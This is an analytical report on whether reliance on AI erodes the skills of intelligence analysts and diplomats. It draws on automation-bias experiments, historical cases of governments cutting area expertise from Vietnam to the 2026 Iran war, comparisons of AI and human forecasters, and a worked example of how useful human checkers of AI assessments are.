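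A translation can also be accurate word for word and still mislead. An Iranian official who quotes half a line of poetry may expect listeners to supply the other half, which contains the threat. Diplomats are also sometimes deliberately ambiguous. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English leaves open whether this means all the territories, while the French, "des territoires occupés", can more easily be read as all of them. Someone translating the French into English has to decide whether to write "the", and a person who reads only the translation cannot see that the translator made that choice.

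Current language models may handle each of these problems well when a user asks the right question, such as whether a phrase is a quotation or has a second meaning. But a user who knows no Persian has little reason to suspect any particular sentence. A linguist who checks machine translations therefore needs much the same knowledge as one who translates from scratch, and may get less of the practice that maintains it.

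It is unclear whether government linguists have become fewer or less skilled since machine translation improved, and there appear to be no public figures that track this over time. Language skill is easier to measure than other parts of analysis. The US armed forces test their linguists' reading and listening with the Defense Language Proficiency Test, and the State Department's Foreign Service Institute tests diplomats.

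A fall in average scores would not be enough to show that AI was the cause, because the closure of university courses could also produce weaker recruits. Stronger evidence would be a fall in the same linguists' scores after they began using machine translation, with a smaller fall among colleagues who still worked mainly from originals. Neither the armed forces nor the State Department appears to have published such a comparison.

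### What intelligence professionals have written

Intelligence professionals have written a good deal about AI. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, notes that earlier work on improving intelligence with AI has focused on analysis, and cites articles going back to 2019. Little of this writing discusses how AI affects analysts' own abilities.

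The June 2026 article in the same journal, which raised concerns about fluent machine-written text, does discuss trainees. A professor at the National Intelligence University thinks in it that AI can reduce the exchanges in which mentors teach junior analysts to understand a problem and develop sound judgement. She adds that analysts who are short of time may accept AI-written material uncritically, and that analysts may gradually shift from interpreting evidence themselves to checking the machine's interpretation. She did not measure how often juniors met their mentors before and after an office adopted AI, or test what they learned. She also considers translation well suited to AI because it gets foreign-language reports into use faster, but translating is one of the ways junior linguists learn.

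In *Judgment Under Tempo* (September 2026), Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, says that digital platforms which reward speed and easily readable results can make deep understanding harder to sustain. He thinks this effect is unintended and rarely causes an immediate error. He calls the article an essay and presents its claims as an argument. If he is right about the delay, an agency would not discover the problem by counting mistakes during a trial of new software.

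In the introduction, Martin likewise describes a concept, intelligence as delegation, and mentions no experiment. The concept is still useful. An analyst who has AI interpret a report is delegating part of a job that a leader has already delegated, so the leader now depends on both the AI's interpretation and the analyst's ability to check it.

Philip Baxter, who teaches intelligence analysis at James Madison University, makes the most confident prediction. He writes in Centrum Balticum that AI tools "will have a negative effect on the capacity of the analyst", however much the algorithms improve, because analysts will hand over too much of their thinking. He refers to early research but doesn't identify it. The experiments on students and programmers make some loss plausible, but they are not strong enough to justify his certainty, especially about people who already have the skill.

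Other professionals worry more about adopting AI too slowly. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, also from September 2026, that the agencies could become obsolete before they realize it unless they change. Both dangers could be real, since an agency that is too slow for its readers loses influence even if its specialists are excellent.

### Who follows the machine's advice?

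The best-known experiment on automation bias in national security did not involve national security staff. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; final version 2024) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a partly obscured picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

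People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The result suggests that a short introduction to AI might do more harm than good if it gives people confidence without teaching them where AI fails. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people whose backgrounds already differed and did not train anyone.

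They thought the public was a fair substitute for military personnel, because they saw no reason why the two would perform this task differently. A later experiment casts doubt on that assumption. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds in which they received advice, and the public in 23%. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar.)

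Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that their military and AI training may help. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, before anyone received advice, they were right 77% of the time, while the public was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice from any source. If this explains the difference, the best protection against a machine's mistakes may be skill at the task, which specialists would lose if AI did the task for them.

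The two groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended an American academy, more of them were men (72%, compared with 43% of the public sample), and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the source of advice as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in training (4.6%). Whether the source was human or AI made little difference. The public hardly responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in ordinary life, but the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy.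 An analyst who trusts a system because its supplier calls it well tested could make the same mistake.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Too little trust can also be fatal. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

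The experiment tested cadets rather than analysts, and recognising the shape of a tail in ten seconds is not much like weighing conflicting reports for a week. No version with serving analysts or diplomats appears to have been published. Such a study would show how readily they accept a machine's advice, but not whether using AI had changed what they could do without it.

To find that out, an agency would need to test the same people without AI before and after they began using it, ideally alongside colleagues who started later. No agency is known to have published results from such a test. It may be too late to get a clean baseline for summarising open sources, because US agencies already use Osiris for that. The CIA could still get one for drafting key judgments if it tested its analysts before introducing the planned AI "co-workers".

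## What happened when governments cut area expertise?

Governments have gone into several foreign crises with few experts on the country involved, because they had dismissed them or had never hired enough. In five such cases, from the 1950s to 2026, more specialists would probably have given leaders a better picture of events, but it is much less clear that the leaders would have acted differently. AI had nothing to do with the first four cases, and in the fifth, the US State Department gave reasons other than AI for its layoffs.

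### The China specialists and Vietnam

During the Second World War, the State Department had a small group of officers who knew China well. Two of them, John Service and John Davies, were missionaries' sons born there. They reported in 1944 that Mao Zedong's Communists had wide support and might well defeat the Nationalist government that the United States was backing. After the Communists won in 1949, Senator Joseph McCarthy and others accused these officers of helping to "lose" China. The department dismissed Service in 1951, forced another China specialist, John Carter Vincent, to retire in 1953, and dismissed Davies in 1954. Service won his job back in the Supreme Court in 1957, but the department never let him work on China again and sent him to Liverpool as consul.

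In 1965 President Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, wrote in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995) that senior officials had known little about the region and had lacked experts to consult, largely because of these dismissals. He thought this was why he had mistaken China's fierce rhetoric for a plan to dominate the region and underestimated how far nationalism drove Ho Chi Minh's movement.

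Service and Davies would have been in their fifties in 1965, the right age for senior posts. They had watched Chinese Communists win support by fighting a foreign occupier, so they might have recognised something similar in Vietnam. But they were not specialists on Vietnam, and McNamara had an obvious interest in blaming his mistakes on a lack of advice.

He also had better advice than his memoir suggests. In October 1963 INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, used the Pentagon's own statistics to argue that the war was going worse than before. The Pentagon complained, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk agreed to consult it before his department issued more military appraisals. In June 1964 the CIA's senior estimators told Johnson that if South Vietnam and Laos fell, probably no other country in the region would quickly become communist, except perhaps Cambodia. Johnson escalated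 anyway, partly because he feared Republicans would accuse him of losing Vietnam as they had accused President Truman of losing China.

The dismissals may therefore have done more harm by frightening the remaining officers than by removing expertise. James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, argued in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that the department's Far East bureau had lost its best China experts and that the officers who remained had become cautious. They had seen colleagues lose their careers over reports that turned out to be right.

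### Iran before the revolution

The United States had never employed many Iran specialists, and it did not cut their number before the revolution of 1978–79. The CIA asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out why it had failed to see the revolution coming. His 1979 post-mortem, later published in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), describes a handful of analysts covering Iran. Few people in the US government knew Persian. American officials had also kept away from the shah's opponents for years to avoid offending him, so the analysts received little reporting on the clergy.

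In August 1978, after months of protests, a CIA paper said that Iran was not in a revolutionary "or even a 'pre-revolutionary' situation". The shah left the country the following January, and Ayatollah Khomeini's followers took power within a month. In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy and took its staff hostage.

Khomeini's supporters circulated his sermons on cassettes, but American analysts made little use of them. More Persian speakers would have helped here. Someone who had listened to the tapes and talked to the people who bought them would have found it harder to treat Khomeini as a marginal figure.

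But Jervis blamed much of the failure on how the analysts reasoned. They assumed that the shah would order a full crackdown if the protests really threatened him. Since he had not, they concluded that the protests did not threaten him. The belief was plausible, but only the fall of the regime could disprove it, and an analyst with perfect Persian could have made the same mistake.

The shah was also hiding his cancer from the Americans, and his illness may have contributed to his hesitation. Sir Anthony Parsons, the British ambassador, was surprised too, and later wrote that his embassy had lacked imagination more than information. The sociologist Charles Kurzman argues in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004) that even Iranians could not have known a revolution was coming, because each person's willingness to join depended on how many others seemed likely to. If he is right, specialists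 could have told President Carter that a revolution was possible, but not that it would happen.

### The cuts of the 1990s and the attacks of September 2001

After the Soviet Union collapsed, US intelligence agencies lost nearly a quarter of their staff in a decade, largely because they did not replace people who left. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's clandestine service gained only 25 newly trained officers in 1995.

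An earlier joint inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees, which preceded the commission, found that the agencies had backlogs of untranslated material, too few linguists, and a readiness level of only 30% in the languages that terrorists used most. On 10 September the National Security Agency intercepted two messages suggesting that something would happen the next day, one of which said "tomorrow is zero hour", but it did not translate them until 12 September.

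A same-day translation would not have stopped the hijackers, because neither message gave a target or a method. More linguists in earlier years might have found better clues in the backlog, though nobody can say what. Machine translation could have relieved this shortage more easily than those in the other four cases, because much of the problem was the volume of material.

Other mistakes had little to do with languages. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not ask for them to be put on the watchlist until late August 2001, though passing on the names required no Arabic. The CIA also had a unit devoted to Osama bin Laden, and the President's Daily Brief of 6 August 2001 included a warning that he was determined to strike inside the United States. The language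 shortage that the inquiry measured was real, but it was probably not the most important failure before the attacks.

### Britain and Russia before 2014

After the Cold War, the British Foreign Office moved people and money away from Russia. It closed its language school in 2007 and relied on outside teachers until it opened a new one in 2013. The European Union spent years negotiating an agreement with Ukraine for closer trade and political ties, but Ukraine's president refused to sign it in November 2013. Protesters drove him from office in February 2014, and Russia annexed Crimea in March.

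In February 2015 the House of Lords EU Committee published *The EU and Russia*, its report on how Britain and its partners had handled the crisis in Ukraine. The committee found a strong element of "sleep-walking" into the crisis. It believed the Foreign Office and governments elsewhere in Europe had lost analytical capacity on Russia, which had weakened their ability to read political changes there and respond to them. It also thought they had assumed for too long that Russia was becoming a democratic European country.

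Specialists who read the Russian press and knew people in Moscow might have challenged that assumption earlier. They might also have told ministers how strongly the Kremlin objected to the EU agreement, which officials in Brussels had treated largely as a trade matter. The committee heard from retired diplomats who knew Russia well and regretted the loss of such specialists. Their testimony is informed, but it may also reflect specialists' tendency to think their own subject deserves more staff.

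The Foreign Office replied that nobody could have predicted the scale of Russia's intervention. This reply is self-serving, but it may be partly true. President Putin said in a 2015 documentary that he had ordered the return of Crimea at the end of an all-night meeting on 22–23 February 2014. If so, no analyst could have discovered the decision in January, although a good one might have warned that Putin would consider it. Governments with more Russia specialists than Britain were also surprised. The committee's finding is therefore better evidence that Britain misjudged Russia's intentions over many years than that it missed a specific warning in early 2014.

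### What the State Department cut in 2025

On 11 July 2025 the State Department sent dismissal notices to more than 1,350 people. Lee (2025), in *Days after Supreme Court go-ahead, State Department fires over 1,300 employees*, reports that they went to 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers. The Intercept's *DOGE Cuts Left U.S. Unable to Help Americans Stranded in Iran War* (2026) puts the numbers at 1,070 and 276, and adds that the department later took back some of the officers because it had dismissed them in error. By March 2026 more than 3,800 people had left the department since Trump's return to office, including those who had retired or accepted an offer to resign.

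The US State Department gave several reasons for its cuts, none of which involved AI. It said it was cutting "non-core functions" and duplicate offices. NPR (2025) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was eliminating 132 offices and had complained to senators that 40 people had to approve a memo before it reached him. In a letter to Congress, the department also said it wanted to end programmes that the administration considered ideological, particularly on refugees and human rights.

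Rubio described the process as closing offices rather than choosing people to dismiss. The department could therefore lose skills it meant to keep. Foreign Service officers move between countries and subjects every few years, and only those working in the United States at the time received dismissal notices. An Arabic speaker with years of experience in the Gulf could lose her job because she was working on another subject in a U.S. office that was being closed.

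The State Department does not publish staffing figures for the Foreign Service, so the number of Middle East staff it has lost is uncertain. Tau (2026), in *How State Department cuts of Middle East experts affect U.S.'s handling*, reports that the Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs, which handles policy towards 18 countries, lost more than 80 people. A dismissed employee compiled this estimate by surveying colleagues, and the department did not dispute it. The Intercept says the bureau lost close to 80 between August and December 2025, after the July notices went out, so the two figures may not cover the same departures. The department also merged its Iran office with its Iraq office.

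The people the department let go included 13 Arabic speakers and four Persian speakers, according to a draft letter by former Foreign Service officers that Tau cites. These 17 may be a small share of the department's speakers of these languages, but training one officer in a language can cost $200,000.

Losses at INR affect independent checks most directly. David Abramson, who covered Russian foreign policy there and resigned soon after the layoffs, writes in *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency* (2026) that the department dismissed six of the bureau's analysts. Five were senior, with an average of 15 years' experience. He says one of the six had spent nearly 20 years on Russia's relations with the Middle East, including Iran. According to Abramson, INR is too small for analysts' subjects to overlap, so unlike the CIA, it cannot bring in a colleague to cover a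 gap during a crisis. Abramson wrote for The Steady State, an advocacy group of former national security officials, and he is plainly angry. According to the Kyiv Independent's *US State Department fires senior Russia and Ukraine analysts in recent layoffs*, the New York Times had been unable to establish how many analysts INR lost, and reported that several people working on Russia and Ukraine remained.

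The department also abolished the Bureau of Energy Resources, which had about 80 people. It kept those who worked on critical minerals and renewable energy and moved the bureau's functions to the economic bureau. Erik Holmgren, who ran the office for energy diplomacy in the Middle East and Asia, told CNN that his entire staff had lost their jobs. One of their aims had been to make it harder for Iran to deliver oil. An employee quoted by The Foreign Service Journal (2025) said another targeted office had worked to keep Iran from getting materials that have civilian uses but can also help make weapons of mass destruction.

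### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated against American allies in the Gulf, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, nearly stopped. Crude rose above $100 a barrel. Trump said of the retaliation, "Nobody expected that. We were shocked."

The fighting stranded many Americans. On 2 March, after many airports had closed, the department told Americans to leave more than a dozen countries and territories. People who called the hotline that Rubio announced the next day heard a recorded message telling them not to rely on the government for evacuation. The department later said it had helped nearly 50,000 Americans and arranged more than 60 flights.

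Former officials' case that expertise was missing is strongest for this evacuation. The Bureau of Consular Affairs, which helps Americans abroad, had lost 102 people in the layoffs, including its whole rapid-response team of consular officers. The dismissed Foreign Service officers included people who had managed evacuations from Lebanon in 2006 and from Afghanistan and Ukraine. About 250 dismissed officers were still on the payroll when the war began, because the department did not complete their dismissals until May. Many had security clearances and volunteered to come back.

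The department turned them down, telling a former member of the rapid-response team on 5 March that there were "no opportunities" for dismissed officers on its Middle East consular task force. Maryum Saifee, another dismissed officer, said the task forces were short of staff and that she and her colleagues spoke Arabic and Persian. *The war in Iran has left hundreds of U.S. diplomats in limbo* (Kelemen, 2026) quotes her account of the reply: "The State Department said, no. We're not interested." The department said the task force was fully staffed.

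If the volunteers are right about how useful they would have been, the department was short of expertise partly by choice, because it could have had them back at once at no extra salary. By September 2025 it was already bringing in a new entry-level class, which a spokesperson told Government Executive (2025) would fill positions that the reorganisation had kept. *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs* (Heckman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department was looking for mid-career recruits too, while the people it had dismissed were having little luck in the hiring process. That search does not prove that the department lacked experienced people in March, but it fits poorly with the claim that the layoffs removed only redundant positions.

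Two former energy officials, who remained anonymous because they feared reprisals, made a more modest claim in interviews for *‘It’s shocking how poorly prepared the administration is’* (Rogelberg, 2026). They accepted that their bureau would not have prevented the war, but said it could have identified vulnerable gas fields and worked out how to reroute supplies if Iran attacked them. The bureau also had contracts with firms that track oil tankers, and contacts at companies such as Chevron and BP who could have helped it estimate how much oil was already at sea. One official was certain that Rubio would at least have heard about the risks.

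Governments have worried about the Strait of Hormuz for decades, and officials did not need an energy bureau to know that Iran could close it. The bureau's former staff would have been more useful for details that are hard to assemble quickly, such as which cargoes had already left the Gulf. The department says that its energy teams are "performing better than ever" and points to their work with allies on releasing oil reserves. In May 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted with bipartisan support for a bill to create a similar bureau.

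### Did the cuts cause the trouble?

The State Department denies that the cuts hindered its response to the Iran war. Its spokesman, Tommy Pigott, said the reductions "are not having any negative impact on our ability to respond". He told the Associated Press that its story relied on outsiders and former officials who did not know what they were talking about. Scripps News' *State Department denies claims that staff cuts have hindered Iran war response* (2026) reported that he later said no layoffs had affected overseas operations helping Americans in the field. That may be literally true, because the layoff notices went to people with domestic assignments. But Washington offices run the task forces and support the embassies, so the cuts could still have affected the response.

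Much of what went wrong seems to have come from how the administration made decisions. Tau's sources say that a small circle around Trump decided on the attack without the usual advice from experts in the departments, and that the recommendations of diplomats still in their posts were ignored. According to former officials, war games run by the US military and private organisations had already shown that Iran would probably retaliate against American allies, so the administration could have learned this without more specialists. Chris Backemeyer, who resigned from the Near Eastern bureau in 2025, said that the leadership "did not want to hear any advice from career people". He was running for Congress as a Democrat and had been a major supporter of the nuclear agreement with Iran that Trump abandoned, but others describe the same thing. A White House spokesman did not really contradict them.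 He said that Trump and his senior officials make the decisions, and dismissed those who complained about not being consulted.

Secrecy may explain part of the evacuation trouble. A government that plans a surprise attack cannot easily tell a million of its citizens to leave beforehand. The ambassador in Jerusalem offered his staff the chance to go, while some other embassies in the region made no such arrangements. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, blames this on the department leaders' decision in February not to move staff and their families out of several places before the attack. Additional area specialists in Washington might have argued against that decision, but they could not have overruled it.

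Nearly all the testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. The dismissed officers want their jobs back or want others to recognise what the department did to them, and the department is defending its reorganisation. No independent inquiry appears to have examined the matter, as inquiries did after the Iraq war and the attacks of 2001. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the department dismissed people with relevant skills and then declined to use them when they were available, but nobody has shown how many Americans would have got home sooner with their help.

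Later figures from the union cover the whole service rather than its part in the war. CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) gives the union's estimate that the Senior Foreign Service, the top ranks of career diplomats, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026. The American Foreign Service Association's *The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026) reports that 89% of respondents to the union's survey of active members said policy changes had hindered their work, and 56% cited harm to national security and crisis response. Only 1,061 of the 6,400 members who received the survey, or about 17%, answered it. Unhappy diplomats were presumably more likely to reply than contented ones, as the department also pointed out. The estimate of senior ranks does not have this problem, but it does not show how many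 of those who left were area specialists.

### How much can five cases show?

People remember these five cases because a crisis followed. If a government dismisses its experts on a country and the country stays quiet, no committee investigates. To judge whether cuts make failure more likely, one would also need to know how often governments cut expertise without harm and how often they fail with all their specialists in place.

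Many cuts probably cause no visible harm. When Britain closed its language school, it ended in-house teaching for diplomats bound for many countries, but the House of Lords investigated a crisis over only one of them. After 1989 the United States had less reason to watch Poland, Hungary and what was then Czechoslovakia for signs of war, and no crisis there exposed a lack of specialists. The State Department's reorganisation of 2025 affected more than 300 bureaus and offices. Reporters have written most about those that dealt with the Middle East, energy and evacuations, because the war created a need for their work. Some of the others may have been as redundant as the department said, while some may be needed in a crisis that has not happened yet.

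Failures by fully staffed agencies are easier to document than failures that followed cuts. One example is the error that the Army's expert rocket analysts made in 2002. In September 1962 the US agencies, which had a large corps of Soviet specialists, judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and photographs showed the missile sites the following month. In 1973 Israel's military intelligence had many officers who spoke Arabic and did little but study Egypt and Syria. They were convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft and missiles to counter Israel's air force, so they explained away its preparations until hours before the war began. Their shared expertise may have made the mistake worse, because so many knowledgeable people agreed.

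A historian who looks only at failures cannot tell whether cuts made them more likely without also counting the teams that did not fail. Suppose a government has 100 country teams, cuts 40 of them, and badly misreads six countries over the next decade, four of which had lost their specialists. The failure rate is then 10% for the teams it cut and about 3% for the rest, which would suggest that cuts are harmful, though six failures are too few to be sure. But if the government had cut 67 teams, about four of the six failures would be expected among the cut teams even if cuts had no effect. No one appears to have counted the teams for any real government.

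The cases are more useful for showing how thin expertise does damage. The clearest harm came in 2001, when the agencies collected material that nobody had time to translate. In Iran in 1978, too few people were in a position to notice that everyone shared an untested assumption, although the Israeli example shows that a larger staff can miss this too. INR had no backup staff in 2025, so a single dismissal could leave it without anyone on a subject. An agency can go years without noticing such gaps, until it needs the expertise it lost.

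People who had important parts of the right answer had little influence on the decision in the cases of Vietnam, the aluminium tubes and the Iran war of 2026. Dismissing specialists can make this worse, because those who remain learn that they may lose their jobs if their reports displease their superiors. In the union's 2026 survey, diplomats described pressure to make their reporting fit the administration's political views.

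Some evidence also comes from a success, the American warning in late 2021 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Many allies doubted it, even though they had Russia specialists of their own. Abramson says INR had a key role in the warning, but he worked there at the time and may overrate it. The United States also had unusually good secret information about Russian plans. The specialists and the secret information probably each made the other more valuable, so it is hard to say how much worse the warning would have been without the specialists.

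The four older cases can't show what happens when specialists stay in their jobs but let AI do their reading. In each case, the government had too few knowledgeable people or its leaders ignored the ones it had, and lack of practice was not the problem. Those governments also had no AI that might have filled the gap. An agency that relies on AI would have had a translation of the intercepted messages on 10 September and a summary of Khomeini's sermons on the day they appeared. It would still have needed someone to ask whether the shah's failure to order a crackdown really meant he was safe.

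## If AI judges better than the specialists, is anything lost?

A government that loses its specialists might lose little if AI makes fewer mistakes than they do. AI systems already forecast political and economic events about as well as the best human forecasters, at least over a few months, and people who overrule a more accurate AI tend to make its answers worse. But specialists who are wrong more often than the AI can still catch many of its errors, as long as their objections lead someone to re-examine the evidence instead of reversing the answer. This works only if specialists and AI make different mistakes, and nobody appears to have measured whether they do in intelligence work.

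### The case for trusting the machine

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected about 28,000 predictions from experts on politics and economics, such as whether inflation would rise or war would break out in Korea. According to Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock describes the experts as "pretty seriously overconfident".

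AI forecasters have improved quickly. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions covered topics such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, a man in Texas, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

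AI is also much cheaper and faster to consult. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to make it. The AI company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Governments have begun to buy such services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another such company, has worked for the British government.

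An AI is also easier to test than an analyst. An experienced analyst can't forget how an old case ended, but a developer can give an AI only the information that existed before a past event, record its forecast, then wipe its memory and try again with different instructions. The test fails if the model learned the outcome during training, but developers can choose events that happened after training.

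### How close is the contest?

The Cup is weak evidence that AI has overtaken the best people, because anyone could enter and the strongest human forecasters may not have. From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a more careful comparison between the combined forecasts of ten professionals and those of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. Over 99 questions the bots trailed by an average of 1.25 points, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had trailed by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

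The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached a similar result with a different test. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, takes some questions from prediction platforms and generates others from statistics such as share prices. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on the questions from prediction platforms. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It plans to test superforecasters again this autumn.

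Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters, who normally work in teams, worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions. It also suspects that AI systems rely on the market prices they see. An older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price they were shown. This is therefore not a reason to prefer people, but it matters to an intelligence agency, which often needs to know things that no market covers, such as what a foreign cabinet decided last week.

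Copying prices cannot fully explain the AI systems' performance, because 17 of them also ranked above the superforecasters in early results on the questions generated from statistics. The best AI forecasters now seem close to the best people on questions that events will settle within months. But intelligence analysts are neither superforecasters nor the experts Tetlock studied.

### How well do analysts forecast?

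Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that one government's intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities, and 94% of these were on the correct side of 50%. By the paper's figures, always betting on the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time. Unlike Tetlock's experts, the analysts were underconfident. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters.

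The two groups had different tasks. Tetlock mostly asked his experts about the next one, three or five years, while the analysts chose what to forecast and looked no more than about a year ahead. Mandel and Barnes also excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened, although the analysts still scored well when these were included as partial or uncertain outcomes. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 further forecasts and found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

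Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling events that would happen from events that would not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.951 and the juniors 0.909. The difference may come from experience, or from the unit promoting its better forecasters. Either way, an agency that lost its senior analysts would have lost some accuracy, at least before AI.

Tetlock thinks others have overstated his early findings. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the experts had trouble beating outsiders and simple extrapolation, but were not as bad as chimpanzees throwing darts. The researchers also scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear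 weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Knowing the subject may have helped with nuclear weapons because a bomb programme takes years and needs particular equipment.

This result partly contradicts the view that long-term political prediction is pure guesswork. But the samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and their advantage depended on how history turned out. It would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. Nobody yet knows how AI would do over 25 years. A forecaster at Mantic told Hindustan Times that people probably still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a proper test.

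No published study appears to have given serving analysts and current AI systems the same questions and the same secret evidence. Until someone makes that comparison, an agency cannot know which is more accurate at its own work.

### People who overrule a better machine

A specialist working with AI may judge worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI usually did better than people without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

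The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |
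| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves or the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones also could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject. If the suggestion is right, analysts who lose their skills would become worse both at making their own judgements and at using the AI's. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

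The experiments tested older AI systems. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, there are now more tasks on which a person working with AI does worse than the AI alone. But the participants may also have had too little chance to improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such research does too little to help people learn, which keeps them from adapting how they work with the AI. Analysts might adapt over years on the job, although they often wait a long time to find out whether a judgment was right.

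In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. That is only one way to use a specialist, and it may be a bad one if the AI is more accurate.

### What is a less accurate checker worth?

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 assessments, each answering a yes-or-no question, and 50 are wrong. A specialist reads them all and flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. That makes 30 justified flags and 95 false alarms. These figures are hypothetical, since no agency has published real ones.

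If each flag reverses the assessment, the specialist corrects 30 errors and creates 95 new ones. Total errors rise from 50 to 115, so the agency would be better off ignoring the specialist. If each flag instead triggers a review of the evidence, the agency can find 30 errors in 125 reviews, or one error for about every four reviews. A random sample of 125 assessments would contain only about six errors on average.

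Now suppose the checker has lost skill, or never acquired it, and flags only 20% of the wrong assessments while still raising 95 false alarms.

| | Specialist | Deskilled checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assessments flagged, out of 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Right assessments flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Errors left if every flag reverses the assessment | 115 | 135 |
| Errors left if a perfect review follows every flag | 20 | 40 |
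| Reviews needed to find one error | 4.2 | 10.5 |

A checker can therefore be less accurate than the machine and still be useful, because its flags help the agency decide which assessments to re-examine. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of that usefulness. If we count each flag as a verdict of "wrong" and each unflagged assessment as a verdict of "right", the specialist is correct 88.5% of the time and the deskilled checker 86.5%. A manager who compared those percentages would see a small decline, and could miss that the agency now finds a third as many errors.

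The reviewers also have to be good. Suppose they confirm 80% of the errors that reach them but also reject some sound assessments. When they review the specialist's flags, they do more good than harm as long as they reject fewer than about 25% of the sound assessments that were flagged. When they review the deskilled checker's flags, the limit is about 8%. Reviewers who know no more than the checker could easily exceed that.

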